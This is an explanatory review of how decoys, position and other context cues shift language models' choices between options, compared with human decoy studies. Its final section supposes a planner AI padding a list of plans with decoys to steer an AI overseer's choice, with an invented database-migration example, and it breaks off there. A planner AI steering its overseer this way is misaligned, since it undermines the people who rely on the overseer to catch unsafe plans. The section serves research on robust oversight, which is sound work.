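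Some accuracy is probably lost because several labels can fit the same message. A question about a late card might deserve a "yes" for both "card arrival" and "delivery time", and only a comparison shows which fits better. Li and colleagues found a related pattern when they asked Jev about three labels of which exactly one could apply. The three "yes" probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and they differed from the choice probabilities by 0.09. A threshold tuned on yes/no questions therefore should not be reused for choice questions, or vice versa.

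Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two models they ran themselves. Kev-4B scores each option independently and then rescales the scores. They gave Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, the whole list of options in its prompt and read off the probability of each option's name. The accuracy figures in this table cover only contested texts, so they are lower than the earlier figures for Jev.

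| Model | Typical shift, one added option | Accuracy, 2 options | Accuracy, 255 with unrelated padding | Accuracy, 255 with same-domain padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 0.747 | 0.578 | 0.592 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 0.20–0.52 | 0.729 | 0.627 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | 0.549 | 0.497 | 0.510 |

Kev-4B nearly satisfied independence of irrelevant alternatives but lost the most accuracy as the list grew. A model can keep the odds between two answers stable and still be wrong if an incorrect third option outscores both. Qwen3.5-4B-Base had the least stable odds, but it barely beat chance even with two options, so its large shifts are weak evidence about stronger language models.

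### A rarely chosen survey answer

Removing an option can reveal the same dependence. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) describes work from 2022 with LaMDA and PaLM, two now-retired Google language models. Johnson compared the models' probabilities for answers to the World Values Survey with people's answers in different countries, and found that the models repeatedly violated independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

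When asked "How important is family in your life?", a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important", odds of 12 to 1. If "not at all important", which had received very little probability, is removed, the figures might become 75% and 15%, or 5 to 1. The log-odds between these two answers would fall by ln 12 − ln 5, or about 0.88 nats.

The example also breaks regularity, because adding "not at all important" raises the probability of "very important" from 75% to 84%. Johnson averaged the probabilities over several wordings of each question, which can create a violation of IIA even if the model obeys Luce's rule for every wording. Averaging cannot create a violation of regularity, because if adding an answer never raises the probability of "very important" under any wording, it cannot raise the average either. However, Johnson gives the numbers as an illustration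 and does not report how often or how strongly the models behaved this way.

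## Why do added options change a language model's choice?

An added option can change a language model's choice because the model scores every option from the whole prompt, including the added one. This explains how a decoy can have an effect, but not why it would help the option that dominates it. The model could favor that option because of human habits in the training text, later tuning, or sensitivity to order. No experiment has settled the question, mainly because the studies of causes tested other biases or other kinds of third option. Some dependence on the list may also be reasonable, since a chooser can learn something about the market from a list.

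### Options read together

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how much an added option changes these scores in 12 models. Each model chose between financial portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The researchers read the scores directly from the seven open-weight models. For the five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

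They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others, and turned the log-odds shift into an index:

Index = 2 / [1 + exp(|log-odds shift|)]

The index is 1 when the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the shift grows. The averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, with 0.301 for GPT-4o and 0.503 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. On a single menu, an index of 0.920 would mean a shift of 0.16 nats, 0.503 a shift of 1.1 and 0.122 a shift of 2.7. Sampling noise probably lowers the averages for the commercial models but not for the open-weight ones.

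The gap between Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B mostly reflects how strongly each model responds to changes in general. Buchanan and Foster also fitted a utility to each model, measured in percentage points of expected return. One point of utility moved the score by 1.48 nats in Gemma 4 but by only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing the typical shifts by these figures makes them equivalent to about 2 points of return in Gemma 4 and about 4 in Llama. These estimates are rough because the index is an average over menus, but they make Llama's shift the larger of the two, while Gemma 4's is larger in log-odds. Comparing log-odds shifts between models can therefore mislead if one model is more decisive than the other.

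Both of the other portfolios dominated the third, so it was not an asymmetrically dominated decoy, and the index doesn't record the direction of the shift. The result therefore shows that the list of options affects the scores, but not that the models show an attraction effect. It also doesn't contradict the hiring experiment, in which a third candidate inferior to both rivals changed the target's share little, because large shifts in opposite directions on different menus can leave an average share almost unchanged.

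Reading the options together seems necessary for most of this dependence, because Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, showed almost none. Other text in the prompt can have a similar influence. In one test, Sun and colleagues placed eight unanswered shopping problems about other products before the question. Seven open models chose the premium product 49% of the time on average when all eight problems described a practical purchase, and 74% when all eight described an indulgent one. If problems about other products can change how a model interprets a choice, another product on the same list plausibly can too.

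It is less clear what changes inside the model. In one theory of human choice, context alters how much weight people give to price and quality, and there are similar theories about decoys. Sun and colleagues tested this idea for their shopping cues. If it applied to models, an indulgent cue should make a model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, and 12% showed the reverse of both. The cues changed the models' choices but did not reliably change the weights in the predicted way. Decoys could work differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that an effect seen in both people and models has the same cause in both.

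### Human choices in the training text

Language models learn mostly from text written by people, so a model might acquire decoy effects from the evidence of human choices in reviews, forum posts and sales reports. A model could also learn from descriptions of the decoy effect itself. Popular accounts often use the example of a magazine that offered a web subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, and both together for $125. If this example appears many times in a model's training data, the model might repeat the choice described in those accounts when given a similar menu.

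If models were reciting decoy examples from their training text, the effect should be strongest on menus that resemble those examples. The hiring maps fit this explanation poorly, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo responded to decoys on menus of nurses and welders, which look nothing like a list of magazine subscriptions. This is weak evidence, however, because a model can generalise from a few examples. Knowing about the effect could even weaken it, since books usually present decoys as a sales trick. A more direct test would be to remove the passages about decoys from a model's public training text and retrain it.

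Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether cognitive biases in general come from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, or from the finetuning that follows. They used two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. The researchers tuned each model on both datasets, a method they call cross-tuning, using three random seeds for each combination, which gave 12 tuned models.

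They scored every model on 32 biases and treated each model's scores as one profile. If biases come from finetuning, models finetuned on the same instructions should have similar profiles. If biases come from pretraining, models with the same pretrained base should have more similar profiles, even after finetuning on different instructions.

The profiles grouped mainly by base model. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is close to zero when groups overlap, was 0.104 for groups based on pretraining, 0.028 for groups based on instructions and 0.014 for random groups. For example, OLMo's belief bias on valid arguments was −0.20 after tuning on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after Flan, while T5's was +0.08 and +0.10. Changing the instructions made little difference and did not reverse the direction of either model's bias. The overall pattern also appeared in six models that other teams had made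 from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

A silhouette score of 0.104 is still low, so models with the same pretrained base have only somewhat more similar profiles. In a finer analysis of individual scenarios, grouping models by their finetuning instructions also did better than chance, scoring 0.034 against 0.066 for grouping by pretraining. Finetuning therefore also affected the profiles, though less than pretraining did.

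The decoy effect was not among the 32 biases, so these results bear on it only by analogy. They also don't isolate the effect of human choices recorded in the training text. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training data, and Itzhak and colleagues say the mechanism within pretraining remains open. Their experiment makes pretraining a plausible source of decoy effects, but it doesn't show whether a model learned them from records of shoppers' choices, from textbooks that describe the effect, or from neither.

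### What tuning can add

Pretraining may determine which biases a model is inclined to show, while tuning may make it follow the question closely enough to show them. This would reconcile the emphasis on pretraining with *Instructed to Bias*, the earlier product test, in which tuning often raised a model's decoy score. Itzhak and colleagues similarly distinguish "latent" from "observed" bias, although they infer latent bias from behaviour and do not measure it inside the model.

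Differences between a base model and its tuned version may also come from chance in training. Three copies of OLMo tuned on the same Tulu-2 data with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status-quo bias, the preference for an existing state of affairs. Three copies of T5 tuned on Flan scored +0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns. Most biases varied less, but changing the seed can reverse a model's bias. The earlier product test had only one tuned model for each recipe, so a change of 0.2 in its decoy scores could be statistically reliable for that model and still be weak evidence about the training method.

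Finetuning can change a model's preference substantially when that preference is the training target. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have one of two attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one more cautious. They used the odds that each attitude implied for each menu as training targets, and report that the model's choices then matched them closely. General instruction data has no such target, so its modest influence in the cross-tuning experiment does not mean that training aimed at decoys would fail.

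### Order, labels and the middle position

Many models strongly prefer one position in a list when they have no other basis for choosing. Buchanan and Foster tested this by offering models two identical portfolios. Their score is 1 if a model splits its probability evenly and 0 if it always picks the same label. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, which means they gave one label more than 95% of the probability. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000 and GPT-4o 0.009, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836. Replacing the letter labels with random ones did not meaningfully change the results, which suggests that a preference for the letter "A" is not the main cause.

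When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability on every menu tested. Buchanan and Foster conclude that position matters only between identical portfolios and therefore doesn't harm the user. Their design doesn't fully support this, because they averaged the results from the two orders before checking whether the better portfolio got the higher probability, which removes most of the influence of position. A model could favour a worse portfolio in one order and still pass this check.

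Yin and colleagues provide evidence that position can override a preference. They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between CVs and between wall colours for a child's room. At temperature zero, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time in all 12 colour comparisons, whichever colour was there. At temperature one, where answers vary more, the models showed a significant preference for one colour in eight of the 12 comparisons. In those eight, position had led the model to choose its less preferred colour in one of the two orders, rather than just breaking a tie. Yin and colleagues call such preferences fragile.

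The models tended to choose the first option when the options were good and a later one when they were poorer. In lists of three, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes preferred the middle. GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle colour in the second-lowest of four quality groups, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 83% of the time in the lowest. In one group, by contrast, Llama 3 8B never chose the middle and split its choices evenly between first and last.

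A preference for the middle position can look like a compromise effect. Suppose an experimenter lists three calculators from cheapest to most expensive. The mid-priced one is also in the middle of the list, so a model that always picks the middle position will choose it every time, whatever the prices. A list of two has no middle position, so the mid-priced calculator's share might rise from 50% to 100% when the experimenter adds the third. If the experimenter uses all six orders instead, each calculator is in the middle twice and gets a third of the choices, and the apparent compromise effect disappears.

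The reversed decoy effect that He and Liu found in GPT-4o-mini may have the same source.

Position bias does not explain all dependence on the list. In Buchanan and Foster's published results, the correlation between the scores for position bias and for the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is only about 0.24, although they say that position bias and IIA failures are closely linked. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose between identical portfolios entirely by position, yet its odds were among the steadiest when the third portfolio was added, with an index of 0.802. Gemma 2 9B split identical portfolios fairly evenly (0.797), but its odds were among the least steady (0.327).

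### Why near-ties expose decoy tests

Decoy tests use closely matched rivals because small effects are easier to see when the choice is nearly tied. A shift of 1 nat in the log-odds can move a share of 50% to 73%, but it moves a share of 99% only to about 97% or 99.6%, depending on its direction. Near-ties also make every other small influence more visible, including position and the candidates' names. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, preferred a candidate called Christopher Taylor to one called Andrew Harris in 64% of 128 comparisons, although Yin and colleagues had chosen the names to avoid racial and ethnic associations.

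Using every order protects against the simplest errors but not all of them. Let d be the model's preference for the target in log-odds, and let b be the bonus for whichever of the two rivals comes first. The target's share against the competitor is then:

Target first: 1 / [1 + exp(−(d + b))]

Target second: 1 / [1 + exp(−(d − b))]

In the invented example below, the model slightly prefers the target throughout, with d = 0.5. The third option is irrelevant, but the longer list weakens the position bonus. The shares exclude choices of the third option.

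| Menu | Position bonus | Target first | Target second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and competitor | 4 | 98.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| With a third option | 1 | 81.8% | 37.8% | 60% |

The target's average share rises by nine percentage points even though the third option has not changed how the model rates either rival. The model slightly prefers the target, but the position bonus masks this preference more in the pair than in the longer list. Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages gives 0.5 in both rows, which correctly shows no shift. If the model strongly preferred the target, for example with d = 10, the target would win almost every time in both rows and its average share would barely change.

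This artefact could explain some of the product results, but it can't explain the hiring results, where the target lost share when the competitor dominated the third candidate.

Testing on near-ties also limits how far any result applies to ordinary use. Yin and colleagues deliberately selected pairs in which neither option consistently won, so their figures describe hard cases rather than the average list. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with shopping cues, which had the largest effects when a model was least certain without them.

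### Larger models and longer reasoning

If decoy effects came from careless processing, larger models and longer reasoning should reduce them. No experiment covered here isolates the effect of either in a decoy test. The nearest evidence is three studies published in 2026 that tested cues on two-product menus without decoys. They can show whether size and reasoning make models resistant to context in general, but not whether a model would resist the influence of a dominated option.

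In Sun and colleagues' shopping test, model size had no consistent effect on sensitivity to the cues. The two largest of four Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ran with their default reasoning, were more sensitive on average than Qwen 3 32B. Letting the Qwen models reason for up to 4,096 tokens did not reduce the effect of the cues, and significantly increased it in the 8B and 14B versions.

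Halimeh and colleagues found that reasoning weakened one influence and strengthened another. Their agents made 21,600 choices while shopping for groceries in a web browser. They ran on six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one condition the shop had preselected a product, and in another it labelled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment to three decision models, TypeSafe's Jev, Microsoft's Decision-1 and Liquid AI's d1, which choose without generating any reasoning. Without a nudge, models in both experiments chose the target product close to 50% of the time, because each product was the target half the time.

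| Chooser | Chose the preselected product | Chose the product with the satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, no reasoning | 92% | 96% |
| Language models, high reasoning | 86% | 98% |
| Jev | 99.9% | 82% |
| d1 | 99.4% | 96% |
| Decision-1 | 97.5% | 75% |

The averages combine language models that behaved very differently. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 84% of preselected products, but with high reasoning it kept only 48%, which is about chance. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label in 91% of choices without reasoning and 99% with it. The larger models accounted for most of the drop in preselected choices, and the smaller ones for most of the rise in labelled choices. Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted this split and treat it as tentative.

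Both groups interpret the results using the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, with a preselected product appealing to the first and a satisfaction label to the second. Kaltenpoth and colleagues point out that their decision models responded more to preselection than to the label, the reverse of language models with high reasoning. But language models without reasoning also followed the label slightly more often than the preselection, so the absence of reasoning alone cannot explain the reversal. The two experiments also differed in their task wording and browser software. And keeping a preselected product takes no action, so a high rate of keeping it may partly measure how often models take the shortest route through the shop.

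A model can reason about a satisfaction label, but preselection gives it little to reason about. With a dominated decoy, reasoning could weaken or strengthen the effect. The model might notice that the decoy is worse than the target, discard it and compare the two remaining options. It might also treat the target's clear win over the decoy as an argument for the target. Simonson (1989) found that the attraction effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. This favours the second possibility, because a chain of reasoning resembles such a justification. Longer reasoning therefore may not make a model less susceptible to decoys.

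### When the list carries information

Some economists have argued that a change in the odds, which has so far counted as an error, need not be one. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen describes a person invited to tea by an acquaintance. The person would stay for tea rather than go home, but would go home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. The offer changes the choice between tea and going home only because it reveals something about the host.

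Birger Wernerfelt applied a related argument to shopping in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (1995). Many buyers don't know how much an extra feature is worth to them in dollars, but they have some idea of how their needs compare with other people's. If the products on sale reflect what buyers want, someone with average needs can sensibly pick the middle one. Adding a more expensive product changes which one is in the middle and may also change the best guess about what an average buyer needs.

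A language model that recommends products often has even less information than Wernerfelt's buyer, because it must guess a stranger's tastes. A list of expensive cameras points to a different customer from a list of cheap ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may infer a user's preferences from the context, which could explain why the frontier models in their test were the most sensitive to context. A quality rating can also be hard to interpret alone. A phone rated 40 looks poor if the reader assumes most phones score 70, but better beside one that costs the same and scores 30.

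The argument fails when the added option provides no relevant new information. Jev's odds between two banking intents shifted when researchers added the name of a news topic, which has no bearing on what a bank customer wants. Adding a slightly weaker nurse also seems to provide no information about the other two, since the prompt already gives every candidate's experience and states that both qualifications matter equally. A paraphrase of an existing option adds no information about the world either.

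Wernerfelt's inference also fails when someone chooses the options to influence the result, because it depends on a list that reflects the market. If a seller adds a $438 phone that nobody is meant to buy, a buyer who treats that phone as ordinary evidence about phone prices will draw the wrong conclusion. A careful chooser would give the list less weight after learning who wrote it, but a model usually can't tell who wrote it from the options alone.

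An experimenter could separate learning from a decoy effect by giving the model the same information in both conditions. Both prompts would describe the third phone's price and rating, but only one would offer it for sale. If the model had only learned about the market from the third phone, it should choose between the other two in the same way under both prompts. Any remaining shift would depend on the decoy being available to choose. Phantom decoys, which are visible but unavailable, come close to this design. They tended to help the target in the hiring experiment, which is compatible with learning. But unlike ordinary attraction decoys, they were better than the target, so the result does not show how much of the ordinary attraction effect learning could explain.

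## Are language models more susceptible to decoys than people?

No study has shown that language models are more susceptible to decoys than people. In the most direct comparison so far, people showed an attraction effect on new product menus, and language models imitating those people did not. But the models chose the target so often even without a decoy that the menus were a poor test of whether one could influence them. Models often respond more strongly than people to other influences, such as default options and expert recommendations, but those work differently from decoys.

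The size of the decoy effect in people also varies a great deal. In the 1982 experiment, a decoy raised the target's share by nine percentage points on average. In a British supermarket chain, it raised the share by one or two points, and on a flight-booking site any effect was too small to detect.

### Numbers, pictures and words

The participants in 1982 saw each option as two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin tested other presentations in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014). According to *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024), Frederick and colleagues found the effect in four of five tests with numerical attributes. When participants instead saw pictures of fruit, read descriptions of quality or tasted a drink, the effect appeared in only two tests, and in some the decoy lowered the target's share.

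Yang and Lynn (2014) ran 91 choice scenarios. According to Kato and colleagues, the effect was significant in 24% of the 37 scenarios that used only numbers (about nine) and in 4% of the 54 that used images or verbal descriptions (about two). Two significant results in 54 tests is no more than chance would produce at the 5% level. But a small effect can miss significance, so these counts don't show that the other 80 decoys had no effect.

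Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same volume of the *Journal of Marketing Research* with *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect*. The dispute is mainly about whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. In *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) recount one argument from the debate, that computerised experiments may reveal little about purchases in physical shops, but online shops are closer to the laboratory because they often reduce quality to a numerical rating. They add that strong existing preferences and difficulty in seeing that one option dominates another particularly limit the effect.

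Most decoy tests on language models describe each option with a few numbers, the format in which people show the effect most reliably. The fair human comparison is therefore a laboratory test that also uses numbers. Comparing a model's choices from a table of prices and ratings with a shopper's choices from a shelf of bottles would exaggerate the model's susceptibility.

### Wine, flights and fan subscriptions

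The supermarket figure comes from *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain between August and October 2019. The records did not list what was on the shelf, so the researchers inferred each customer's options from the wines bought at the same shop on the same day. They used ratings on Vivino, a wine website, to measure quality.

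They picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one wine was cheaper and the other had a better rating. When the cheaper wine beat the average of the other wines on both price and rating, the log-odds shifted toward it by 0.08 nats, or about two percentage points from an even split. When the better-rated wine did so, the shift toward it was 0.04 nats, or about one percentage point.

The shift was larger when the favoured wine dominated more of the others, as expected if dominance caused it. But the shops chose their own stock, which may reflect their customers' tastes. Devine and colleagues adjusted for the number of wines and for their average and best prices and ratings, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Their method also misses any wine that nobody bought that day, including the purest decoys.

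The decoy effect was much weaker among people who bought wine often, probably because they know which wine they like and pay less attention to the others. A language model has never tasted either wine, so occasional buyers may be the better comparison, although a model may have read many reviews of both.

Rafai and colleagues had more control over what customers saw, because they ran a randomised experiment on a flight-comparison site in 2019. The site normally highlighted two itineraries above its search results, the cheapest and the fastest. For some users, it also highlighted a decoy, a third itinerary that was dominated on price and duration by only one of these two. In the 146,851 searches where a decoy was available, highlighting it made no significant difference to users' selections. About 17% of users selected at least one itinerary and about 5% selected a highlighted one, with or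 without the decoy. Users picked the itinerary that dominated the decoy about as often as the one that didn't, at roughly 2% each.

The one exception among twelve subgroup comparisons was flights more than 28 days away, for which 2.26% of users chose the target and 1.72% the competitor (p = 0.028). With twelve independent comparisons, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 by luck is about 46%. For flights leaving sooner, fewer users chose the target (1.63%) than the competitor (2.03%), with p = 0.075.

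Two features of the experiment limit what this null result can show. The decoy was already somewhere in every user's search results, so the experiment tested the effect of highlighting it, not adding it. The estimate is also less precise than the number of searches suggests, because few users chose a highlighted flight. The published figures imply a margin of error of about four percentage points either way in how these users split between target and competitor. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the wine data, but it would probably have detected a nine-point effect.

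Kato and colleagues report a positive result from pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They emailed 7,584 artists who offered two plans, encouraging them to add a decoy, and did not email 994 others. In their example, the two plans cost 300 and 500 yen, and the decoy costs 1,000 yen but gives the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. Only 4.4% of the emailed artists in the analysis added a decoy, compared with 0.9% of the others.

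Kato and colleagues estimated the effect of a decoy on artists who added one because of the email. In effect, they divided the difference in sales between the two groups by the difference in uptake, which was 3.5 percentage points. Dividing by such a small number multiplies any accidental gap in sales between the groups by almost 30. The estimated effect was significant only for artists in the middle half by earlier sales. The researchers describe it as a rise of about 5.7%, but their estimate is a coefficient of 5.75 on the natural logarithm of sales, which would mean that sales grew about 300-fold. Neither figure is a usable measure of the effect.

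The extra sales came from more subscribers, with no significant change in the average payment. An attraction effect would change how subscribers divide between the two original plans. In a separate analysis, the average price paid across those two plans rose in the same middle group (p = 0.049) but not significantly overall. A 1,000-yen plan also may not be a true decoy on this site, because some fans want to give an artist more money.

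### People and their digital twins

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the same new menus to people and to their digital twins. Each twin is a language model whose prompt contains one person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality and earlier decisions, and which must answer new questions as that person would.

In the decoy test, 501 Americans and their twins each made three hypothetical purchases. One menu offered a pair of products, another added an asymmetrically dominated decoy, and the third added an extreme option intended to make one of the pair look like a compromise. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, described in text by price and quality. The researchers wrote the menus for this experiment, so they could not have been in the models' training data.

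Peng and colleagues also tested default options in choices about organ donation and green energy. The table shows how much each influence changed the log-odds of choosing the option it was meant to help. The values are twice the published regression coefficients because the researchers coded the two conditions as +1 and −1.

| Influence | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy added (attraction effect) | +0.36* | −0.48 |
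| Extreme option added (compromise effect) | +0.12 | −1.08* |
| Green energy as the default | +1.00* | +0.28 |
| Organ donation as the default | +0.18 | +1.84* |

An asterisk marks a coefficient that differs from zero at the 5% level.

The human attraction effect would raise a 50% share to about 59%, which is very close to the 1982 average. The twins showed no attraction effect, and their estimate has the opposite sign. If the two estimates are treated as independent, they differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

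This does not show that the underlying model is immune to decoys. Across all menus combined, the twins chose the target far more often than people did. The fitted difference was 2.84 nats, enough to raise a 50% share to about 94%. Because the twins so rarely chose the competitor, a decoy could add little to the target's share. The estimate for the twins also has twice the standard error of the estimate for people, as expected when one option is chosen nearly every time.

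The compromise figures compare the target with every other option on the menu, including the added option, so the drop among the twins may mean only that they chose it often. People showed no compromise effect on average, though those who spent longer on their choices did.

A twin's task also differs from a shopping assistant's, because the twin has to predict one person's choice. A model could therefore be susceptible to decoys in its own recommendations and still predict that a sensible customer would ignore one. Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among five ways twins distort human behaviour.

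The results on defaults suggest that the choice of materials can affect a comparison. The organ donation question used the wording of a famous earlier experiment, and the twins showed a large effect while people showed no significant effect. The green energy question used altered company names, and the pattern was reversed. Peng and colleagues suggest that the organ donation experiment may have appeared more often in the models' training data. Two questions are too few to establish this, but if it is right, a comparison based on a textbook decoy menu could make models look more susceptible than they are.

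### Defaults, suggestions and star ratings

*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) provides the broadest evidence that models are easier to influence than people. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves the options and their prices essentially the same. An earlier version, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), describes the task in detail.

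The player chooses one of several baskets. The baskets hold different numbers of each type of prize, and each type is worth a known number of points. The contents start hidden, and the player normally spends two points to reveal how many prizes of one type a basket holds. The researchers had the models play the same games as the human participants in an earlier experiment. They compared four nudges: offering one basket as the default, suggesting a basket, reducing the points needed to reveal some information, and revealing certain information at the start.

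In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, people chose a particular basket 51% of the time when there was no default and 88% of the time when that basket was the default. With the default, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose it 94% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini 99%, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini 100%. In the paper's 2025 version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it between 89% and 91% of the time, which was not significantly different from people.

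Models and people differed more in how they responded to suggestions. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time, while the eight models in the 2025 version took it between 62% and 99% of the time. When the suggestion came after the player had already chosen, people switched to it 34% of the time. Most models switched more often, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did so only 13% of the time and o3-mini 15%. When the game made some information cheaper, most models were less likely than people to start with it, but three were more likely.

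Models that follow a nudge more often than people do can still score higher. The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, so it was a good choice on average. When the default was available, the four models that always took it earned about 179.5 points, compared with 174.9 for people and 183.6 for perfect play. Late suggestions gave clearer evidence of susceptibility, because the models sometimes gave up a better basket for the suggested one. The 2026 paper reports that recent reasoning models can come closer to human levels of sensitivity, though they do so inconsistently and use substantial computation.

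Cherep and colleagues used newer models and more realistic products in their shopping experiments. They tested 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 pairs of products in a simulated online shop. The ten sales cues included an expert recommendation, a "best seller" message, a limited-time offer and free shipping. For the human baseline, 30 participants each made 50 choices between the same products.

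Among people, the order of the products changed the probability of choosing one by 4 percentage points. A higher rating changed it by 5 points, a lower price by 9.4 and a persuasive message by 9.9. The largest effects among the models exceeded 90 points. The researchers describe the models as often three to ten or more times as susceptible as people. "Susceptible" describes order effects better than rating effects, because an assistant that nearly always picks the higher-rated of two similarly priced products is behaving sensibly if the customer has given no preferences.

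None of these cues is a decoy, and the main shopping experiments offered only two products. The suggestion experiment sometimes added a basket, but it recommended that basket to the player, whereas a decoy is meant to be rejected.

Strong sensitivity to cues could even make decoys matter less. A model that reacts sharply to small differences in price or rating will seldom find the options about equally good, and a decoy can change its choice only when they are fairly close. But when they are close, the model might also react sharply to the decoy. We can't tell from results on cues which effect would be larger.

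### What a fair comparison needs

Much of the confusion about whether models are more susceptible than people arises because studies use different measures and sets of options. In the early product test by Itzhak and colleagues, GPT-4 chose expensive targets 38 percentage points more often when a decoy was present, four times the human average from 1982. But the 1982 study used different products, and GPT-4 answered at the equivalent of temperature zero, which can exaggerate a shift. The hiring experiment had no human participants. Liu and He compared people with models in their study of medical articles, but the two groups read the articles under different conditions.

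Researchers first need to give language models and people the same new menus, in the same format, with and without the decoy. They should also report every option's share, so that readers can check both regularity and the odds of choosing the target over the competitor.

Near-ties are harder to arrange, because a group of people can split evenly even when few of them are indifferent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decoy shifts every chooser's log-odds by 0.5 nats toward the target. A model that is indifferent between the two products will go from choosing the target 50% of the time to choosing it 62% of the time. A group in which half the people choose the target 95% of the time and half choose it 5% of the time also starts at 50%, but its members have firm preferences.

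| Chooser | Target's share before | Target's share after | Shift calculated from the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indifferent model | 50% | 62% | 0.50 nats |
| People with firm preferences | 50% | 52% | 0.10 nats |

The model looks about five times as susceptible as the people, although the decoy affected the model and each person equally. Switching from percentages to log-odds doesn't correct this, because averaging over people with different tastes has already hidden most of the decoy's effect on them.

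One solution is to find a near-tie for each person and each model separately. An experimenter could offer a pair of products, adjust the price of one until the chooser picks each about half the time, and then add the decoy. Each person would have to choose repeatedly, with other questions in between so that they don't just remember their last answer. Peng and colleagues' participants each saw only one menu of each kind, so we can't tell from their data who was close to indifferent.

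The sample sizes are not comparable either, because 501 answers from one model with one prompt come from a single chooser, not from 501 as in a sample of people. The uncertainty in a comparison should therefore reflect the number of people and the number of models, and both should be tested on enough different menus.

Giving a model many personas does not remove this difference. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers varied less than people's. Across all their studies, the twins predicted individual answers with an average accuracy of 0.748, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information. Much of a twin's answer evidently comes from the underlying model, so 501 twins are not equivalent to 501 independent people.

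It would also help to express each decoy effect as the price cut that would change the same person's or model's choices by the same amount. If a decoy helps a $350 phone as much as a $20 discount does, the effect is worth $20 for that person or model. This measure corrects for some people and models reacting more strongly than others to any difference between options, which is a problem even when comparing language models with each other.

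The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested in 2025 whether access to a language model makes people less susceptible to decoys. Such an experiment compares people who have a model's help with people who don't, so it can't show whether models or people are more susceptible. The result also depends on what people ask the model and whether they follow its advice.

Finally, the answer depends on which people the model is compared with. Kato and colleagues review experiments in which the attraction effect was stronger among people who relied on intuition or had just done a mentally tiring task. The frequent wine buyers showed a much weaker effect than the occasional ones. A model could easily be more susceptible than an unhurried expert but less susceptible than a tired shopper, so an employer or shop deciding whether to use a model would need to know which kind of person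 it would replace.

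## Can a padded list of plans mislead an AI overseer, and what would prevent it?

A padded list of plans might mislead an AI overseer, but nobody appears to have tested this directly. An AI overseer here is a language model that chooses among plans, answers or actions listed by another AI system, the planner. Tests on decision models show that such a choice can depend on options that are almost never chosen. The evidence that a decoy can push the choice in a particular direction comes from choices among products, job candidates and toll roads, not from overseers. Some safeguards remove the dependence on the list, but they also stop the overseer from comparing options side by side, which can make it less accurate.

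### The argument in steps

Suppose a planner has to move a company's database to a new server and an overseer picks the method. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Duration | Risk of losing data |
|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 2 hours | 1% |
| B (competitor) | 8 hours | 0.1% |
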